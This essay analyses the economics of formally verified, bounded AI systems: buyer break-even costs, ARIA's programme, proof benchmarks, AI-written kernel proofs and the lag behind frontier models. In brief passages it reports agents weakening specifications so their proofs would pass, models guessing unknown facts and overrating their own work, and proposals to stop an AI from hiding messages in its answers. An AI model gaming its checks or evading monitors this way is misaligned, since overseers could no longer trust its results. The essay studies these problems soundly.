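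Human review is often cheaper than the bounded system. Suppose the unconstrained system fails on 1% of tasks, the bounded one almost never fails, and a reviewer who costs $20 a task catches 90% of failures. If S is still $40, the buyer should use the unconstrained system without review when a failure costs less than about $2,200, add a reviewer when it costs between $2,200 and $20,000, and choose the bounded system when it costs more than $20,000.

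The test counts only losses that the buyer pays. A company with $10m can't lose more than that, even if its AI causes a $1bn accident, so it will buy too little safety unless regulation or compulsory insurance leads it to buy more.

### ARIA's criteria and four possible uses

Dalrymple listed seven criteria for an early application of the gatekeeper. Most of them make the break-even test easier to pass:

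| Criterion | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| The job needs high trust, and unreliability is holding AI back | Failures are costly or frequent |
| Scientists understand the system and can measure it | The world model can be accurate |
| Small differences at the start don't swamp the forecast | The proof can cover a useful length of time |
| A predictor or controller already exists | The buyer can measure what the guarantee costs |
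| Better control would be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year | Many tasks share the fixed costs |
| The problem comes in sizes from trivial to beyond today's methods | Developers can start small |
| The data are unbiased, or the team has a plan for bias | The specification is less likely to miss a harm |

Balancing supply and demand on a power grid meets most of these. Suppose an operator adjusts its power stations every five minutes, and a certified controller uses an extra $40 of fuel each time, or $4.2m a year. If a large blackout costs $500m, the controller pays for itself if it prevents one every 119 years. But the operator could never confirm such a small reduction in blackouts from experience. It would have to trust the proof, and the world model would have to be dangerously wrong less than once in 12 million decisions. Existing software and staff already prevent most blackouts,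 so the controller may have few left to prevent.

If the drug supply for a clinical trial fails, a hospital may run out and a patient may miss a dose. The organisers can guard against this by shipping spare stock, so a proof is most attractive when the drug is expensive or spoils quickly. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless large numbers average those out. A hospital that recruits two patients a month is too small for that, so a cautious model would have to allow for a wide range of demand, and the proved plan might itself need a lot of spare stock.

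Telecoms is a weaker case. One of ARIA's examples is assigning radio channels to phones so that transmitters use less energy. A poor assignment might briefly slow a download. If each poor assignment costs one cent and the certified controller's failure rate is one percentage point lower, the network operator should give up at most a hundredth of a cent per decision for the guarantee. The operator would have more reason to pay for a proof that no setting can shut down the whole network.

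Network security buyers have strong reasons to choose a bounded system, because attackers search for flaws, a breach can be extremely expensive, and verified code can be as fast as the code it replaces. Ammann adds that AI tools for finding bugs help attackers as much as defenders, whereas a proof can remove a whole class of attacks. But much of what these buyers want is verified software with no AI in it.

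ARIA's early application projects could have replaced some of these guesses with measurements. In its call for proposals, ARIA (2024) offered £5.4m to ten teams of product developers and end users in safety-critical fields. The teams were to find out what customers needed, start collecting data, and draft models by hand. ARIA planned a second phase worth £8.4m but later dropped it. Its list of funded projects includes no results from the first phase.

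### Products that sell checked answers

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, already sells a related product to businesses that use chatbots, called Automated Reasoning checks, which it released in August 2025. A customer supplies a written policy, such as an airline's refund rules. *VERAFI* (2025) describes how a language model turns the policy into logical rules, each with a version in ordinary language. The chatbot's answers must also be translated into logic so that a solver can check them against the rules.

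The solver's deduction is reliable, but the translation it works from may be wrong. Suppose the airline gives refunds to customers who cancel within 24 hours of booking and at least a week before the flight. If the translation drops the second condition, the solver will correctly deduce from the incomplete rule that someone who books and cancels on the day of the flight can have a refund. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) calls the guarantee from such systems "powerful but conditional" for this reason, and treats translation as a separate point of failure.

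AWS promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), but it also cites "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. The accuracy figure is more useful to a buyer because it allows for mistakes in the process as a whole.

Even an imperfect check can be worth its cost. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, 500 of them wrong, and the check misclassifies 1% of both right and wrong answers. It lets through five wrong answers and blocks 495, along with 95 right ones. If staff spend $10 dealing with each of the 590 blocked answers, the check costs $5,900, or 59 cents per answer. It is therefore worth using if a wrong answer costs more than about $12. The buyer also keeps nearly all the usefulness of a general-purpose chatbot.

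Amazon's market is narrower than the market for chatbots, though. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) names finance, healthcare and legal services as customers, all fields with many written rules. AWS also acknowledges that automated reasoning can't handle ambiguous situations, predict the future or suit subjective decisions. The start-up Pramaana, which returns only answers it can prove, also began with rule-bound fields such as tax. SiliconANGLE reports that Pramaana cites Catala, a French project that has turned parts of the country's tax and benefit rules into working code.

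A correct deduction from true facts can still mislead. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that people routinely infer more than a sentence logically implies. For example, "some of our clients lost money" is true if all of them did, but most readers would assume that others made a profit. Chan and colleagues suggest using language models, which tend to reason as people do, to look for misleading implications in answers that have passed the logical check. The buyer would then get a more trustworthy answer, but would again rely partly on an unproved model.

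### How much general-purpose agents can do

General-purpose agents can attempt far more kinds of work than any bounded system. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% on the same benchmark for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

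Fable still fails on nearly six projects in ten, but a client can often see this and reject the work. Suppose a freelancer charges $500, while an attempt by the agent costs $20 plus $50 of the client's time to check it. Trying the agent first costs $70 and saves an average of about $206 in freelancer fees. At the 2025 success rate, it would have saved only $12.50, less than the $70 cost. In this example, the agent is now worth trying even though it is unreliable and comes with no proof. Few clients could write the formal specification that a proof would require for such work.

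Other failures are harder to notice. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Against the employee standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though they roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. So a buyer can't safely estimate p_u from benchmark scores. The models also tended to rank their own output above better human work, which makes them unreliable for checking whether their own work is good enough.

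Models also guess when they don't know a fact. Artificial Analysis measures how often they do this on questions they can't answer correctly. In November 2026 it reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*). A month earlier it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*).

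Suppose two unconstrained models can each answer 80% of a company's questions. One guesses at 59% of the questions it can't answer, so it gives wrong answers to about 12% of all questions. The other guesses at 4%, so it gives wrong answers to fewer than 1%. A buyer who worries about invented facts can remove most of them by switching to an unconstrained model that guesses less, if it knows as much, so a seller of bounded systems has to beat the most reliable alternative.

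### The robot factory and Dickson's critique

One reader of davidad's plan doubted that anyone could run a provably safe robot factory. If that reader is right, bounded systems will be limited to jobs much simpler than most physical work.

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that if proofs about drones or DNA machines were practical, they would be worth so much money that we would already know of several. His main test case is self-driving cars. They put lives at risk and have attracted heavy investment, yet none comes with a proof that it won't crash.

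His other example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in its onboard software would not cause a failure. The proof did not cover the landing or hardware faults such as a bad transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even a perfect proof of the software would leave the other 80% of the risk.

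A proof that removes the software risk can be well worth buying even if the mission remains dangerous. If it cuts the chance of failure from 50% to 40% on a $1bn mission, it is worth up to $100m to the buyer.

Dickson's objections about modelling are harder to answer. He argues that scientists would have to simulate a human body for years to predict whether a new virus would harm people. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists also lack the data to start such a simulation. Google's researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map a millionth of one brain. Dickson accepts that AI will help to find proofs but sees much less evidence that it will help with models and specifications, which have to come before the proofs.

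Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, replies that a model can be cautious without being precise. To show that a virus can't infect people, it may be enough to show that none of its proteins could get it into a human cell. Entry involves only a tiny patch of the cell's surface. This test would also rule out some useful gene therapies, and she concedes that her full scheme is beyond what can be done today. The method makes the proof easier by giving up useful products, which raises S.

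Steve Omohundro, who wrote an early proposal for provably safe systems with Max Tegmark, suggests an even simpler rule in a comment on Ammann's post. A DNA machine would make only sequences that a biosafety board had approved, so the proof wouldn't need a model of the body. The rule would suit a company that makes the same products repeatedly, but a laboratory that invents new sequences every day would spend much of its time waiting for the board.

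Dickson also criticises advocates for promising a zero failure rate. Martinez Suñe replies that the approach needs only a limit on the probability of harm. Such a limit is enough for a buyer, who needs a known difference in risk and can put a price on it.

A customer must also know that the proof describes the system in use. Dickson points out that nobody can check this for a chatbot accessed over the internet. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which the seller would have to build and the customer would have to trust. Checking is easier for a grid operator, which can inspect a controller on its own premises.

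### Narrow domains

Ammann thinks guaranteed-safe AI suits fields that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic, including grids, supply chains and some research processes. She believes there are more such fields than people expect, but she doesn't expect the approach to produce a safe chatbot. Each product would be narrow, but the same workflow could produce many of them.

In a 2024 talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supported formal verification as part of a wider portfolio but said that many papers claim too much for it. Commenting on Ammann's post, he complained that advocates point to closed, well-understood fields when asked whether the idea is feasible, but to the need for rigorous guarantees on current or near-future AI when asked why it matters. He called the programme "vaporware" and wanted to see a demonstration. Another reader thought this unfair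 so soon after the first papers, but ARIA has since cancelled the award that could have paid for the most relevant demonstration.

Despite his complaint, a verified controller can be worth its price to a grid operator whatever happens elsewhere. The complaint is a reason, though, not to treat such sales as evidence that bounded systems can replace frontier models.

The gap is widest for the most capable AI. To prevent such a system from hiding harmful messages in its answers, Ammann suggests proving that each answer is correct and the only correct one. The AI could then either give that answer or decline. Most jobs have many acceptable answers, and one reader asked what fraction of economically valuable work would qualify. Ammann also allows a looser version that limits the AI's freedom to choose among answers, which would admit more work but give a weaker guarantee.

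### Verified parts around a general model

A factory owner could buy proofs for only the most dangerous parts. A commenter on Dickson's post says, for example, that proofs can show a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at the same time. The commenter considers it hopeless to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown flaw in somebody else's database, because the proof would have to cover software its author has never seen.

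A general-purpose model could therefore plan production while a verified controller stops the machines whenever someone opens a safety gate. The owner would avoid many of the worst accidents without modeling the whole factory. But the controller wouldn't prevent the factory from making dangerous products. That risk is small if the factory makes chairs from approved designs, but large if a superhuman AI designs the products, which is closer to the problem davidad's plan was meant to solve.

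Office agents can work in the same way. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guard for agents that use other software. Before the agent can send a payment or change a record, a proved procedure checks the request against a human-reviewed policy, trusted information about the current situation, and the agent's earlier actions. If the request breaks the policy, the failed proof helps to correct the request. The guarantee depends on the policy and the information being right.

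Suppose a company's AI agent would send one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account, losing $50,000 on average each time. The expected loss is $5 per payment. A guard that allows payments only to approved accounts would prevent most of that loss, and each check might cost a few cents. The guard would not stop the agent from paying a real supplier for a false invoice, so the company might still want a person to review large bills.

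The buyer can put each new frontier model behind the same guard, so S doesn't grow as the models become more useful, whereas it would with a separate bounded system. The guard becomes less valuable only if the new model makes fewer of the mistakes the guard blocks.

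## Does the cost of verification leave verified AI permanently behind?

A guarantee usually puts a bounded system some months or years behind an unconstrained one. The gap widens only if the cost of verification falls more slowly than the cost of AI. Since 2025, AI has made proofs far cheaper to find, but it has done less to reduce the cost of deciding what to prove, describing the world accurately, and checking both.

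### The lag in years

Suppose a guarantee multiplies the cost of a system by k, and the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of r each year. Suppose also that verification gets cheaper at the same rate. After L years, the bounded system will cost k/rᴸ times as much as the unconstrained one costs today. The two prices match when rᴸ = k, so the lag in years is

L = ln k / ln r

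If k and r are both 10, the bounded system is one year behind. If prices fall only threefold a year, it is about two years behind.

| Cost multiple, k | Lag if prices fall 3-fold a year | 5-fold | 13-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 11 months |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 4.3 years | 2.7 years |

For the same money, a bounded system gives a buyer what an unconstrained one offered L years earlier. At the rates METR has measured, an agent that is a year behind can handle tasks only a third to a seventh as long as those a frontier agent can handle. A buyer who can pay k times as much avoids this price lag but still has to wait for verification. If verification takes six months and the price lag is a year, a buyer who can't pay more is 18 months behind.

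The lag stays constant as long as k does. If k doubles every year while AI prices fall tenfold a year, the lag grows by nearly four months a year. If verification doesn't get cheaper, the bounded system's price eventually stops falling, and the system falls almost a year further behind every year. If k halves every year, a one-year lag disappears in a little over three years. The lag can even become negative where a proof replaces expensive tests, as Airbus hopes.

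For a task that nobody can specify, such as giving good advice, no amount of spending can produce the guarantee, so the bounded system never catches up.

### What models can prove

In *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which ARIA's cybersecurity call cites, models had a much higher success rate in Dafny (82%) than in Lean (27%) because automatic solvers handle more of the proof in Dafny. The models usually had five attempts and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure. The researchers rejected solutions that used known tricks, such as telling the verifier to assume the result.

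They also reported rapid progress on DafnyBench, an older and easier benchmark in which a model must add missing hints to a finished program so that the verifier accepts it. The success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. But *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the 96% counts every problem that at least one model solved. The best single model solved about 89%.

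Proving programs correct is still much harder for models than writing them. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes a set of problems in the programming language Rust that was published in May 2026. The creators of the problems tested ten frontier models on them. The reported scores were 92% for writing a program from a description and 14% for proving that a given program met its specification.

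These scores allow a rough estimate of k. If every attempt cost the same and had an independent chance of success, a correct program would take 1.1 attempts on average, and a proof would take about seven more. The verified program would then cost 7.6 times as much as the unverified one. If prices fall 5- to 13-fold a year, that is a lag of 9 to 15 months. The true k is probably higher, because a model that fails once will often fail again for the same reason.

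Whole projects are harder than single functions. In *Vero* (2026), Ye, Lou and colleagues gave agents 43 software projects with a total of 2,705 specifications. To solve a project, an agent had to write the code and prove every specification. The best agent solved 27 projects, and ten of the 43 were not solved by any agent. Failures were concentrated in projects where a property depended on several modules. Agents tended to work on each proof separately instead of first building a library of shared results, and rewriting one module often broke proofs in another.

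### What AI-written proofs cost

AI can now reproduce a large body of expert proofs in a few weeks. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) tested this in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* with Iris, a framework for proving facts about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. They deleted the experts' proofs of 4,257 lemmas, or intermediate results, and had Claude Opus 4.7 write new ones. It proved all of them, 79% at the first attempt. Earlier AI systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in their own benchmarks.

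The proofs took 380 hours of model time, an average of 321 seconds per lemma. An expert who needed two hours per lemma would take more than four years of full-time work. But experts had already broken the theory into lemmas and stated them correctly, which is much of the work. The original proofs were also public, though the model's longer proofs differed from them. In a further test, the model proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean.

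Some smaller projects have published their costs. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), an agent turned two written proofs into machine-checked ones for $139 and $140 in model fees, or about seven cents a line. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) reports $20,206 in model fees for a much larger project in mathematical physics.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026), from MIT, is the closest comparison with seL4. It verifies xv6, a small teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of code. One theorem shows that if the user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of a list of error messages, even if the power fails partway through. The proof covers the compiled machine code and several processors running at once. It also exposed 11 bugs in xv6.

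The two researchers worked with Claude agents for 102 days, and the proof and its supporting files came to 1.6 million lines. They paid less than $3,000 for subscriptions, plus rent for some cloud computers. Paying by the token would have cost about $104,000 for the recorded work, at the prices *Just Type It in Isabelle!* gives for Claude Opus 4.6 and assuming a 90% discount for repeated input.

The researchers' time probably cost more than that. If both worked full time at $300,000 a year, their time would add about $168,000, bringing the total to between $26 and $41 per line of the kernel, depending on the price assumed for computing. The figure for seL4 is $362. The comparison is rough because seL4's figure includes designing the kernel and building many of the proof tools, whereas xv6 already existed and its proof relied on Iris. The two kernels' theorems also differ. Still, the cost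 per line appears to have fallen by a factor of about 9 to 14.

Much larger proofs are now possible for those who can pay. In September 2026, an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. According to The Next Web, about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, or about a century of work for one agent, and OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a post on John D. Cook's blog, put the computing cost of the Lean version of the proof at $1m or $2m, though this is weak evidence.

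Lean also played a major role in a rival group's work on related equations (Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). OpenAI has published its Lean proof, so anyone can check it (The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*).

For roughly the original cost of seL4, a developer can therefore buy an enormous proof search. But mathematicians had already agreed on what the Navier–Stokes problem was, whereas for most software nobody has written down the problem in advance. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that even for the ten other results OpenAI released with Lean proofs in the summer, a mathematician had to confirm that each formal statement matched the original problem.

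### Correct proofs of the wrong property

Programs can pass verification at a high rate even when the proofs establish very little. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an existing method in which a model writes Dafny code for simple programming problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on one benchmark. But 94.7% of the accepted programs didn't state what the result should be, so the verifier mainly confirmed basic facts, such as that the program would finish. Only 1.9% referred to a separately defined specification.

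Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires every program to refer to such a specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% failed on another. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer be at least zero, a program that always returns 0 passes verification, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

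Security software has had similar problems. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote and verified a collection of security programs. One encoder worked for only one choice of settings, and another program derived its keys in a transposed order. Both passed every proof because the specifications omitted the relevant properties.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls validating specifications the central bottleneck. Code can be tested against a specification, but only the user can say whether the specification is right. A request to "remove duplicates" from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 might mean keeping one 2 or removing both, and a model can only guess which. Some choices are also matters of judgement. ARIA's second thesis lists acceptable levels of risk among them, and the people affected may disagree about what is acceptable.

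AI can make this work easier. Lahiri describes a tool that finds inputs for which plausible programs would give different results and prompts the user for the correct one. In a trial with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. Automated checks can also catch mistakes that experts miss. Reviewers had given a "strong" rating to one specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share, but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

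Proofs that take little effort to produce also help find errors in specifications and reference programs. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference program was wrong, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. This method can't detect a specification that is consistent and achievable but differs from what the user wanted.

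### World models, audits and upkeep

The xv6 project shows how much work remains once AI can write the proofs. To trust the theorem about screen output, a person must understand the definitions behind its statement, but doesn't have to read the 1.6 million lines of proof. The definitions come to 4,627 lines, about 70% as long as the kernel, and rely on about 21,000 more lines that describe the processor.

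Kaashoek and Zeldovich also found a serious gap late in the project. They had planned to prove that files survive a power failure, but the theorem assumed that the computer always restarted with a fresh disk, so it proved nothing about saved files. The agents had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers hadn't read all of it and learned of the gap only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

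The world model needed many corrections as well. The researchers started from the official mathematical description of the processor and added models of memory, the disk and other devices. They then ran 77 tests comparing the result with an emulator and two processor designs, and found 35 discrepancies. For example, the disk in their model carried out requests in the order it received them, but the emulator's disk sometimes reordered them. The proof work also exposed an error in the official processor description.

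Computers are an unusually easy case, because engineers design them to follow written rules and can repeat a test as often as they like. A grid operator, by contrast, can't cause blackouts to test whether a world model predicts them correctly. AI can fit models to existing data, but there is little data on rare events.

Updating a proof when the code changes now takes much less work, as long as the specification stays the same. The researchers updated the proof 26 times, each time for a new version of xv6. The median update took 35 minutes of an agent's time and two prompts from the researchers. The slowest took 12.2 hours, partly because the new code contained an extra check that changed the specification. By comparison, one change to less than 5% of seL4's code had required about a person-year of proof work, though most of the xv6 updates were probably less disruptive.

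Changes to a specification remain slow because they affect many proofs at once. When the researchers tried to prove the theorem about screen output, they repeatedly found that their description of the kernel was too weak. Each revision took about an hour, and the next problem often appeared only after they had fixed the last. They now have several agents review a design before starting the proof, which reveals more of the problems together.

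### How human work limits the savings

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the greatest speed-up that is possible when only part of a job gets faster. If a fraction f of the work stays at its old speed and the rest becomes s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Suppose humans still do a fifth of the work. If AI does the rest ten times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 3.6. If AI does it a hundred times as fast, the factor is 4.8. The overall speedup can't exceed a factor of 5, however fast the AI becomes.

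Proofs and proof tools took 20 of the 22.7 person-years spent on the original seL4 kernel project. If AI had done that part instantly, designing and writing the kernel and its specifications would still have taken 2.7 person-years, so the project would have gone about eight times as fast. If AI had also designed and written the kernel, the specifications would still have taken half a person-year, and the project would have gone at most about 45 times as fast. The speedup depends heavily on how much of the design people are willing to hand over to AI.

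For xv6, at least one agent was working for 1,272 of the 2,448 hours in the project's 102 days, according to records that are about 9% incomplete. Infinitely fast agents could therefore have shortened the project by only a little more than half, unless the researchers had kept them busier. The two researchers wrote 6,058 prompts, about 60 a day.

Human work can also widen the lag while the bounded system gets cheaper. In this made-up example, the price of AI falls tenfold a year and the cost of people stays the same:

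| | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained system | $100,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Proof search | $400,000 | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| Human specification and audit | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Bounded system in total | $600,000 | $150,000 | $105,000 |
| Cost multiple, k | 6 | 15 | 105 |
| Lag | 9 months | 14 months | 24 months |

The best remedy is to share the human work. If 100 customers could use the same specification and audit, each would pay $1,000 for them, and k would be only 6 after two years. Metro suppliers already do this with their braking software. But a factory with its own layout and machines would have to pay for most of its world model alone.

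Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, predict a similar divergence for the whole economy. In their model, computing drives down the cost of automating a task, while the cost of checking the result depends on scarce human time. As the two costs diverge, companies find it profitable to use AI whose work nobody has checked properly. The companies keep the gains, while others bear much of the risk. Checking in this model includes any method, not just formal proof. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how quickly this is happening.

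They also warn that AI could reduce the number of people able to check its work. Junior staff become experts partly by doing routine tasks, many of which AI now does. This could affect formal verification too, because someone who has never struggled with a proof may find it harder to notice that a specification is too weak.

Catalini and colleagues argue that using one AI to check another creates false confidence because the two may share blind spots. A proof checker avoids this problem when checking the proof, since it applies fixed rules instead of relying on a model. However, if similar models write both the program and the specification, both may contain the same error about what was requested.

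### Is the gap closing?

Optimists point out that checking a proof takes far less time than producing it. Agents and researchers needed 102 days to produce the xv6 proof, but a 24-core machine can rebuild and check it all in about 81 minutes. Kan and colleagues argue that trusting a proof therefore takes no extra effort, and the only difficulty is whether a model can find one. Bursuc and colleagues expect AI to make bug-free software much cheaper, just as it has already transformed theorem proving.

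Checked proofs also make good training data, because a model can't earn a reward by writing an argument that merely sounds convincing. This helps only if the model can't change what it has to prove. Early in the xv6 project, agents sometimes weakened a function's specification to make its proof easier, so the researchers moved specifications into separate files and told the agents which files to leave alone. Ye and colleagues' grader copies only the permitted parts of an agent's answer into a fresh project and rejects any new assumptions. With such precautions, a proof is a much more reliable reward than a human rating.

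Third, the optimists argue that guarantees become more valuable as AI produces more code than people can review. Lahiri notes that many developers already accept AI-written code with little or no inspection. A proof saves most of the review work when the specification is much shorter than the program, as it is for a sorting function. It saves less for a system like xv6, where the definitions are nearly as long as the code, but it still covers combinations of events that a reader would probably miss.

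Sceptics reply that the same models improve unverified products. If AI makes both programs and proofs a hundred times cheaper, neither k nor the lag changes. AI also improves testing. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* reports that Anthropic's models have found thousands of security flaws, including one in Linux that had gone unnoticed since 2003. The method was little more than asking a model to read each file, look for something exploitable and confirm that it worked. A company that can find most of its bugs this way has less reason to pay for a proof.

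The sceptics' argument is weakest for tasks that stay the same. Models already write correct programs for 92% of the VeriContest problems but score only 14% on proofs, so proof writing has much more room to improve. For software of that kind, k should fall and the lag should close. The same should happen for small controllers if their builders can share a specification and world model. Easier proof writing helps much less with large neural networks, where the main obstacle is that verifiers' bounds become too loose.

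The sceptics have a stronger case about the newest uses of AI. By the time models can reliably prove things about single functions, customers want whole projects, and by the time models can do those, customers will probably want something harder. Each new use also needs a specification that nobody has written yet. Bounded systems can therefore catch up on one task after another and still be years behind frontier models' newest abilities.
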